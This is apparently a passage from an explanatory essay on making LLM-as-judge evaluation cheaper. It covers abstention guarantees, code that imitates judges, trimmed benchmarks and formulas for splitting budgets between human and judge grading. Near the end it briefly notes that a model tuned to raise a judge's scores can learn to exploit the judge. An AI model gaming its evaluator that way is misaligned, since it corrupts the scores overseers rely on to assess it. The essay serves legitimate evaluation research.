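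When the judge abstains, a person still has to decide the case. If it abstained on 37% of the shop's 90,000 soft verdicts, people would have to decide about 33,000 cases. At $0.40 each, that would cost about $13,000, compared with about $900 for a judge that decides everything. Leaving these cases out would distort the results, because they aren't a random selection. Human annotators agreed with the majority 82% of the time on the abstained cases and 90% of the time on the others.

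Jung and colleagues assume that the labelled cases come from the same source as the new ones and that higher-confidence verdicts tend to be right more often. They tested the first assumption by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The target was still met in over 90% of runs.

The original method did less well in later tests. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tried it with two sequences of newer open models on four datasets. The share of runs that met the 85% target ranged from 37% to 91%, and reached the promised 90% in only two of the eight combinations. They attribute the shortfall to cases in which higher confidence didn't bring higher agreement. That may not be the whole explanation, because the procedure starts with a strict threshold and stops at the first failure, so poor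 confidence estimates should mainly make it abstain more. Errors in combining three models' thresholds could also contribute.

Jin and colleagues instead trained a small network to estimate confidence. This raised the success rate in all eight combinations, but again only two reached 90%. The network needs about 3,000 additional training examples per dataset. It also needs the judge's answers under every possible subset of the example comparisons, which takes 155 prompts per case with five simulated annotators and five examples each. That would eliminate the savings in most evaluations.

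Other recent methods follow the same basic plan. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted verdicts if the labelled and new cases are statistically interchangeable. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) covers more cases by evaluating doubtful ones a second way before abstaining. However, it needs the judge's token probabilities and leaves subjective grading to future work. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee from two responses to several by splitting the choice into two stages.

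When models rarely break a constraint, a judge can meet a guarantee of overall agreement without catching any violations. If 95% of the shop's replies are faithful to the leaflet, a judge that confidently passes every reply, like the always-yes rule on MCJudgeBench, meets a 90% agreement target. The shop should instead limit the share of unfaithful replies that the judge passes, which requires a labelled sample with enough unfaithful replies.

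### Programs that imitate a judge

A language model can also write its judging method as code, which can then score each response without calling the model again. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) presents PAJAMA, a system built on this idea. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short Python programs, each following one of ten rubrics such as relevance, readability or logical coherence. The programs score a response by features that code can measure, such as the words it shares with the question or the length of its sentences.

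PAJAMA then compares two responses. It uses up to 500 labelled pairs to set a minimum score difference for each program, and a program abstains when its scores for the two responses differ by less than that. It drops programs that do worse than chance, keeps the best 8 to 21, and combines their votes with weights that depend on how the programs agree and disagree. When the combined vote is close to even, a router can send the pair to an LLM judge.

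| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs per second |
|---|---|---|
| PAJAMA, programs only | 78.1% | 439 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 79.7% | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.8% | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7% | 1.8 |

The programs were 47 times as fast as OLMo-2-13B, an open model of modest ability, and almost as accurate. They were nearly ten percentage points less accurate than GPT-4.1. GPT-4 wrote the labels for two of the five datasets, which supplied 57% of the test pairs, so this gap may be partly due to GPT-4.1 sharing GPT-4's preferences. On the other three datasets, where people supplied at least some of the labels, the programs scored 68% to 72% and GPT-4.1 scored 74% to 80%.

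Routing pairs between programs and an LLM improved accuracy only when the LLM was fairly weak. OLMo-2-7B alone was right on 75.0% of pairs. When it judged only the 32% of pairs on which the programs' verdicts were least certain, the combination was right on 80.0%, more than the model or the programs alone, and ran almost three times as fast as the model. With Qwen2.5-14B judging 42% of pairs, the combination ran more than twice as fast as the model alone but was three percentage points less accurate.

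Huang, Qiu and Sala also used the programs to label 20,000 pairs for training another model. Writing the programs cost $7.21, and they estimate that GPT-4 would have cost $363.97, about 50 times as much. But Rao and Callison-Burch paid $0.37 per 1,000 verdicts for GPT-5.6 Luna, and at that price 20,000 labels would cost $7.40, or somewhat more if the responses are long. The programs therefore save little money at this scale, but the savings grow with every further use.

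Models trained on the programs' labels scored about four points higher on RewardBench, an earlier test of judges, than models trained on GPT-4's labels. All of these models scored between 52% and 62%, and guessing would score about 50%, so the difference is weak evidence about the quality of the labels. On new pairs from the training datasets, the models trained on GPT-4's labels scored five to seven points higher.

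The programs are weakest where quality depends on meaning. Huang, Qiu and Sala acknowledge that the programs may fail on complex reasoning. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, one model trained on the programs' labels was right only 30% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding headings, bullet points and emojis to one of two equally good responses changed 23% of the programs' verdicts, a larger share than for any of the nine LLM judges. A coding agent then edited the programs to ignore this formatting, which cut the figure to 14%, although the formatted response still won about half the time. Swapping the order of the responses never changed the programs' verdicts, but it changed 40% to 94% of the LLM judges' verdicts.

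These results are consistent with the 13.2% accuracy of generated code on soft constraints in VERIF. PAJAMA chooses which of two responses is better overall, and the two often differ in visible ways. One of its rubrics rewards precise numbers and specific details, and "five-year warranty" is just as precise as "two-year warranty", so the programs would probably rate Response B about as highly as a truthful reply.

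### Fixed rules before the judge

Code can also limit the damage when a judge makes mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that improve their own prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. One model proposes a change to a prompt, a second reviews the proposal, and the system keeps the change if test results don't get worse. Fixed rules check every proposal first, for example by limiting the number of edits or confirming that a program can still read the output format. The reviewing model can never override a rejection by these rules.

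This order also saves money because the fixed checks cost almost nothing, a review takes about ten thousand tokens, and rerunning the tests takes tens of millions. In one run with 100 cases, the models used about 15,000 tokens to propose and review a change and about 45 million to evaluate it.

The systems logged 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds. Six were changes that had passed the fixed rules and the reviewing model but then lowered the test results, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Only the full evaluation caught these six, so the earlier checks avoided at most seven full evaluations. One of the seven is doubtful, because Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. There, a change had deleted a judge's rubric, and the software replaced the resulting unreadable verdicts with a middle score of 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the broken judge looked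 like an improvement. An evaluator should count unreadable verdicts separately and never replace them with a score.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge of code quality by rewriting its rubric four times, but the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores was 43% to 46%, no better than with the original. Keeping the original rubric but asking for the reasons before the score raised exact agreement to 52%. This change costs nothing and fits Pan and colleagues' finding that judges do better when they write out their reasons first. The result is weak evidence on its own, because the test had 54 items and the judge matched the reference score on only three more of them than it did originally.

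People had scored only 15 of those 54 items. A model tuned to match human scores had scored the other 39, so most of the test measured agreement with another model. All of Wahi's systems used models from one family, most results came from single runs, and most test sets had fewer than 20 cases. The report is a useful list of things that can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

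Fixed rules also don't stop a judge from misjudging what matters. In one case, a system correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon.

For the bicycle shop, running the programmatic checks before the judge can save money without making the response-level score less accurate. A reply that exceeds 40 words fails as a whole, whatever the judge would decide. If a fifth of replies fail a programmatic check, skipping the judge for them cuts the cost of judging by about a fifth. The constraint-level score still requires the judge's verdicts on those replies.

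### Judging fewer responses

Judging fewer responses reduces the cost of generating answers as well as the cost of judging them. The largest savings come from benchmarks with a fixed set of questions that many models have already answered. Stanford's HELM tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task for about $100,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that Perlitz and colleagues later found that 0.5% to 1% of the computing would have been enough to rank the models in nearly the same order. The same article describes how MMLU was cut from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

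Judging fewer questions can keep a ranking accurate because most questions add little to it. A question that every model or no model answers correctly doesn't help rank them, and two questions that divide the models in the same way are partly redundant. In the standard statistical model of tests, a question that a share $p$ of models get right gives information proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 when half of the models succeed and about 0.05 when 95% do.

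Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had completed. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the resulting agent rankings had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.99 with the full-benchmark rankings. Ndzomga estimates that the shorter tests save about $450 per agent, out of a median cost of roughly $800.

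Agent benchmarks start with dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, and each task may require a long series of actions that can't be shortened. The results are also noisier. On one customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Results also depend on the software that connects the model to its tools, so a task that distinguishes agents well under one setup may not under another.

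The reductions of 200 times and 3 times differ partly because the benchmarks started at different sizes. MMLU shrank to 100 questions and the agent benchmarks to between 15 and 95 tasks, so the short versions are similar in size. Ndzomga also chose the 30% to 70% range partly to remove about half the tasks, so his figures aren't an upper limit on the reduction.

Evaluators need 5 to 10 full runs to choose the tasks, and about 15 for a stable choice. The method fails when few tasks are of medium difficulty, as on the programming benchmark SciCode, where only 4 of 65 tasks qualified. The choice also goes out of date as agents improve and the selected tasks become easy.

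A short test chosen this way preserves models' rankings much better than their scores. If the shop kept only the customer messages on which about half of earlier models had failed, even a good model would look unreliable. To estimate how often replies are faithful, the shop should choose replies at random. For a model that is faithful 70% of the time, judging a random 1,000 of its 3,000 replies would give a margin of error of about three percentage points for a third of the cost, though the judge's systematic error would remain.

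### The methods side by side

| Method | What it saves | What it needs beforehand | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging a small model's scores | About three-quarters of the cost of averaging a large model's | Ideally, a provider that charges for the prompt only once | Repeats the model's consistent mistakes |
| Adding a one-sentence criterion | Nothing directly, but adds two or three points of accuracy almost free | Knowledge of the type of task | Little effect on some types of task |
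| Escalating when scores vary | Nothing compared with averaging a small model's scores | Several scores per response and a tuned threshold | Variation is a poor sign of error |
| Escalating with a guarantee | A third to four-fifths of GPT-4's cost, with one simulated annotator | About 500 human labels from similar cases | Leaves many cases undecided and can miss its target |
| Programs that imitate a judge | Nearly all the cost per verdict; 47 times as fast as a 13B model | A strong model to write them and up to 500 labelled pairs | Rewards formatting and misses false statements |
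| Fixed rules before the judge | The cost of judging whatever the rules reject | Rules for foreseeable faults | Misses faults that nobody foresaw |
| Fewer questions from a fixed benchmark | 99% or more of the computing | Full results from many earlier models | Small differences between models disappear |
| Agent tasks of medium difficulty | 44% to 70% of the tasks | 5 to 15 full runs | Distorts absolute scores and goes out of date |
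| Random sample of responses | In proportion to the responses left out | Nothing | Wider margin of error |

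## How many answers should people still grade?

Once code has checked the hard constraints, the rest of the budget goes to human labels and judge verdicts for the soft ones. The bicycle shop's corrected estimates used a fixed number of human labels, 500. But an evaluator with a fixed budget who wants to know how often a model's replies are faithful to their source has to choose how many replies people should label and how many the judge should check.

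### A rule for dividing the money

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best split between human and judge grading. They use prediction-powered inference without fixing the number of human labels in advance. The judge grades all $N$ replies, and people also grade a random share $s$ of them. If people grade one reply in 40, each disagreement with the judge counts 40 times in the correction, because each reply they grade represents itself and 39 others that they didn't.

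The random error depends on two quantities. $V$ is the variance of the human labels, and $E$ is the judge's mean squared error against people. For yes-or-no verdicts, $V$ is the pass rate times the fail rate, and $E$ is simply the share of verdicts on which the judge and the people disagree. With $c_h$ for the price of a human label and $c_j$ for the price of a judge verdict,

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{N}\left(V-E+\frac{E}{s}\right), \qquad \text{cost} = N\,(c_h s + c_j).$$

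Multiplying the two removes $N$, so the best share is the one that makes the product smallest. Only two terms of the product depend on $s$. One, $c_h(V-E)s$, grows as people grade more, and the other, $c_jE/s$, shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{c_j}{c_h}\cdot\frac{E}{V-E}}.$$

People should grade everything if $E$ is at least $V \cdot c_h/(c_h+c_j)$. This threshold is close to $V$ when the judge costs far less than a person. A model that passes 70% of cases has a $V$ of 0.21, so the judge is useful if it disagrees with people on less than about 21% of verdicts. For a model that passes 90%, the limit is 9%. A judge that disagrees with people on 10% of verdicts therefore helps to evaluate the weaker model but not the stronger one.

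This limit is strict enough to matter in practice. The responses in MCJudgeBench met 85% of their constraints, which puts the limit at just under 13%. The best judge on that benchmark exceeded it, differing from the human labels on 14% of constraints, though merging the "partial" and "no" labels might bring it under the limit.

The tuned version of prediction-powered inference recovers some of the value of the judge's verdicts by giving them less weight. If the judge that disagrees with people on 10% of answers makes equally many false passes and false fails, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by about a fifth for the model that passes 90% of the time.

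### A worked budget

RAND's essay test gives realistic prices of about $6.38 per essay for a non-expert grader and $0.004 for GPT-4.1. Suppose that yes-or-no verdicts on long answers cost the same, the model under test passes 70% of cases, and the judge disagrees with human graders on 10%. Suppose also that the evaluator wants a standard error of 0.02, or a 95% margin of error of about ±4 percentage points.

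With human grading alone, this takes 0.21 / 0.02² = 525 labels and costs about $3,350. With the judge, the best share for people is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.004}{6.38}\cdot\frac{0.10}{0.11}} \approx 2.4\%.$$

The judge then checks about 10,700 responses and people grade about 257 of them. The human labels cost about $1,640 and the judge's verdicts $43, for a total of $1,680.

The judge is over 1,500 times cheaper than a person, but using it only halves the total cost. Even if the judge were free, the evaluator would still need 250 human labels to measure its errors, at a cost of $1,595. In general, the total can't fall below $E/V$ of the cost of human grading, which is 48% here. (The factor-of-two theorem doesn't explain this limit, because this judge is more accurate than the model.) Making the judge more accurate could save much more than making it cheaper, which would save at most another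 $85.

| Judge disagrees with people on | Share people grade | Human labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of verdicts | 0.8% | 54 | $370 |
| 5% | 1.4% | 131 | $870 |
| 10% | 2.4% | 257 | $1,680 |
| 15% | 4.0% | 381 | $2,470 |
| 20% | 11.2% | 503 | $3,230 |
| 21% or more | 100% | 525 | $3,350 |

These totals leave out the cost of producing the responses. Human grading alone needs 525 responses, while the mixed plan needs 10,700. Producing the extra responses costs a few dollars for short chatbot replies, but would cost about $4 million for an AI agent that costs $400 per attempt, as in PaperBench. The evaluator can account for this by adding the cost of producing a response to the price of a judge verdict. If each response costs 10 cents to produce, the best plan uses about 2,300 responses, and people grade 12% of them.

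The exact share has little effect on the total cost. If people graded 1% or 5% of the responses instead of 2.4%, the total would rise by only about 2%. If they graded 10%, it would rise to $1,780, but the evaluator would need only about 2,800 responses, so this is probably the better plan for anyone who doesn't already have 10,000.

For the bicycle shop, by contrast, a human label costs $0.40 and a judge's verdict costs one cent, and the judge disagrees with people on 15.5% of verdicts about faithfulness. Under the rule, people would grade 27% of the replies, and the total cost would be $186, compared with $210 for human grading alone. A tuned weight would lower the total to about $165. Even then, the shop would save less than $50 on grading, after spending $600 on writing and improving the judge's prompt. If it needs only a single score at this precision, it should use human grading alone.

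### Sending people the difficult cases

A random share of cases goes to people under the basic rule, including many that the judge almost never gets wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived an active version, in which a case's chance of reaching a person depends on how likely the judge is to err. If $u(x)$ is the judge's expected squared error on case $x$, the best chance is

$$s(x) = \min\left(\gamma\sqrt{u(x)},\ 1\right),$$

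where the constant $\gamma$ depends on the prices and on how the errors are distributed. Because of the square root, a case where the judge is nine times as likely to be wrong is three times as likely to go to a person. The correction for each labelled case is divided by that case's own chance, so the difficult cases don't distort the average.

Suppose the judge in the worked budget is wrong on 2% of one half of the responses and 18% of the other, so its overall disagreement is still 10%. People would now grade 1.1% of the easy half and 3.2% of the difficult half. This comes to 206 labels and costs about $1,350, a fifth less than before. The active version would save nothing if the judge's errors were spread evenly.

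This method gives every case some chance of reaching a person, whereas *Trust or Escalate* accepts a judge's confident verdicts as they are. If the judge confidently passes every reply that mentions a five-year warranty, a few of those replies will still get a human label, and each will count for many similar replies that don't.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both versions on real data. In one test, they estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's on Chatbot Arena. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the active version needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive labels alone. On a subset with only the clearest and the most uncertain comparisons, it needed about 50%. However, each expensive label was the majority of ten votes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap judge was a small Gemma model trained to predict those votes. Predicting another model's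 votes is probably easier than predicting people's.

The gains were smaller where people had supplied the labels. In one such test, people had marked whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a cited document. Both the active and random versions beat human labels alone, but the active version was only slightly better. In another test, on summaries in several languages, the judge was so poor that even perfect knowledge of where it erred would have helped little. On most of the other datasets, perfect knowledge would have helped a great deal, so the judges' own confidence scores, which the active version relied on, were evidently a weak guide to their errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend the random version when good estimates of uncertainty are lacking.

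Both versions depend on $V$, $E$ and the likely errors, which nobody knows before people have labelled anything. An evaluator can borrow these values from a similar evaluation, as in the Chatbot Arena test above, or have people label the first 200 cases and estimate the values from those. The 200 labels also count towards the final score, as an ordinary human-only sample, but they use up much of the saving in a small evaluation. The worked budget would need about 360 human labels instead of 257, and its cost would rise from $1,680 to about $2,320. The saving over human grading alone would fall from half to 31%.

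A simpler approach is to divide the cases into a few groups in advance. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives each group its own number of human labels and its own weight for the judge's verdicts. A judge may be reliable on questions with one clear answer, such as the capital of France, but poor on open questions, such as how best to cook a hamburger. The evaluator needs only a rough idea of where the judge is weak, and fixes the total number of human labels at the start.

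### Planning the human labels in advance

The cost rule assumes an unlimited supply of responses, but many evaluations have a fixed set. Kim asks how many human labels such a set needs, using a two-stage design in which the judge rates every case and people then rate a random sample. The final estimate uses both sets of ratings. Kim objects to the common practice of using human ratings only to show that a judge agrees with people, then reporting the judge's scores alone.

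The evaluator first works out $n^*$, the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without a judge. If the judge rates $N$ cases and $\rho$ is the correlation between its ratings and people's, the formula for the number of labels people must supply can be written as

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2\,n^*/N}.$$

For a target of 200 labels and a $\rho^2$ of 0.7, people have to rate about 65 cases if the judge rates 2,000, and about 92 if it rates only 400. However many cases the judge rates, people still have to rate at least $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, or 60 here. Having the judge rate more cases saves little human work if the judge is weak. With a target of 100 and a $\rho^2$ of 0.1, doubling the judged cases from 200 to 400 lowers the human labels from 95 to 92. With a $\rho^2$ of 0.8, it lowers them from 33 to 25.

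Kim also shows how to divide human labels between kinds of case. Suppose the judge rates 500 cases of a kind it handles well ($\rho^2$ = 0.8) and 500 of a kind it handles poorly (0.3), and the target is again 200. The plan with the fewest human ratings has people rate 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in total. Kim compares this with a poorly chosen plan that needs 195, but by the same formula, rating the same share of each kind would need only about 101. Across Kim's examples, the saving over rating equal shares was at most 12.9%, and barely 2% when the judge was only moderately better on one kind than on the other.

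The plan depends on a value of $\rho^2$ from a pilot study, and a small pilot can easily overstate it. If the evaluator plans for 0.7 and collects 65 labels but the true value is 0.5, the result is only as precise as 126 human labels, instead of the planned 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

Fixing the number of answers to grade in advance also removes the temptation to keep grading until the result looks decisive. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated evaluations that recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true score at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations. *Confidence sequences*, which are intervals designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5% but were wider on average.

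### When is a judge too weak to use?

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, turns such formulas into practical advice and provides a free software package, evalstats, to apply it. The package takes a spreadsheet of judge scores and human labels and reports corrected averages, intervals and tests. Its measure of a judge's value is the effective number of human labels,

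$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N)},$$

which is Kim's formula solved for $n^*$.

Arawjo advises aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.6. In simulations with 1,000 judged items, a judge at that level made each human label worth about 1.5 labels used without the judge. At a $\rho^2$ of 0.6, each label was worth about 2.3. Below 0.2, or a kappa of roughly 0.43, Arawjo recommends either analysing the human labels alone or improving the judge and testing it again on separate data. The shop's judge of faithfulness has a $\rho^2$ of 0.38, just short of the target.

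Kim argues that even a modest correlation reduces the number of human labels needed. This seems to contradict the lower threshold, but the difference is mostly about how large a saving is worth the effort. A $\rho^2$ of 0.2 could save up to a fifth of the 525 labels in the worked budget, or about $670, for a few dozen dollars of judge verdicts. With 30 labels at $0.40 each, it would save at most $2.40. Evaluators should therefore consider the price of a label as well as the correlation.

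The package requires at least 15 human labels for each model or prompt under comparison, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. That is enough to run the correction but not to measure the judge well. In a sample of 30, a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of cases will differ on about three, and one that disagrees on 20% will differ on about six, a gap that chance could easily produce or hide. The labelled cases must be a random sample that was not used to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge will look better on those cases than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

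The correction is still necessary when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, tests on uncorrected judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one side looks statistically significant.

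Arawjo uses artificial data to illustrate the opposite mistake, missing a real improvement. A student tests whether a new prompt makes written feedback plainer, using a judge that, unknown to the student, scores long texts too highly. The judge's scores for the two versions differ by only 0.08 points on a 25-point scale, and the judge agrees well with the student's own ratings (0.83). After a correction based on 15 human-rated items per version, the plainer version is ahead by 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true gain of 1.5 built into the data.

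### Choosing comparisons for a ranking

If the goal is to find the best of several models, human labels on the weakest ones are mostly wasted. Ranking websites therefore use the votes so far to choose which models to compare next. Their rankings can still be very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in October 2026, the statistically possible ranks of the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard ran from 1 to 29.

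Their method, PP-Rank, combines votes chosen this way with an LLM judge's predictions. They tested it on ten models, with 10,000 simulated human votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the judge saw. Using votes alone on random pairs, the analysis identified the best model with statistical confidence in 38% of trials. Choosing nine in ten pairs to include a model that might still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding the judge's predictions raised it to 74%. A reward model, which scores responses automatically, stood in for the human voters, so real votes might bring smaller gains.

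Choosing pairs this way requires its own correction, because the most frequently compared models would otherwise count too much. PP-Rank divides each vote by the probability of choosing that pair. The test also included the standard tuned version of prediction-powered inference, which doesn't make this correction. When most votes went to pairs among the current top five models, its 90% intervals almost never contained the true gap between models for at least one pair. PP-Rank's intervals contained the true gap at least 88% of the time for every pair.

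Sargent and colleagues also proved that, with an imperfect judge, letting the chance of choosing a pair fall towards zero slows down the estimate of how often one model beats the other. A platform with a good judge can therefore make fewer random comparisons, but it still needs some.

Evaluators may instead want to know how reliable the judge is. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to choose which cases people should label. It draws 20 random subsets, measures how well the judge agrees with the other models on each, and keeps the subset where this agreement is closest to the agreement on the full set. People label only that subset. On 15 datasets, the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection to estimate the judge's agreement with people about as well. The chosen subset is not a plain random sample, so an evaluator who also wants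 to correct a model's score, as evalstats does, should collect a random sample for that purpose.

### Why human labels go out of date

A correction is based on how a particular judge errs on a particular model's answers, so changing either can make it wrong. The problem is greatest when the evaluated model changes. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web tasks attempted by AI agents, with verdicts from experts and judges. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest attempts but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps would therefore get too low a score, even if the judge treated every agent alike. Correcting each agent's score with error rates from the other agents gave results between 9.7 points too high and 18.6 points too low.

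Labelling more attempts by earlier agents is a poor substitute for labelling the new agent's own. In one simulation, Ameur and colleagues sorted attempts into 48 types by length, task and tool use, and estimated the judge's error rates for each type. The average error in the new agent's score was 18.8 points with 600 labels from earlier agents' attempts, and still 7.7 points with 4,800. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's attempts reduced the error to about two points. They don't report how many labels that 12% required, so the comparison doesn't show which method costs less.

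Tuning a model to raise a judge's scores can also lead the model to exploit the judge. Fisch and colleagues point out that the scores can then become much less reliable. People may not detect this loss of reliability if they have graded only the old model's answers.

If the evaluated answers stay the same, the evaluator can test a new judge on the cases that people have already labelled. New labels are needed if someone used the old ones to write the new judge's prompt or to choose it from several candidates. A judge can also change without getting a new name, so it's worth rerunning some labelled cases before each evaluation.

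Old labels remain useful for planning, because the evaluator can use the values of $V$ and $E$ from last month's model to decide how many of this month's answers people should grade. If those values are wrong, the evaluator spends more than necessary or gets a wider margin of error, but the estimate is still correct on average because people grade a new random sample. At the prices in the worked budget, a developer who releases a new version every month would pay about $20,000 a year for combined model and human grading, compared with $40,000 for human grading alone.
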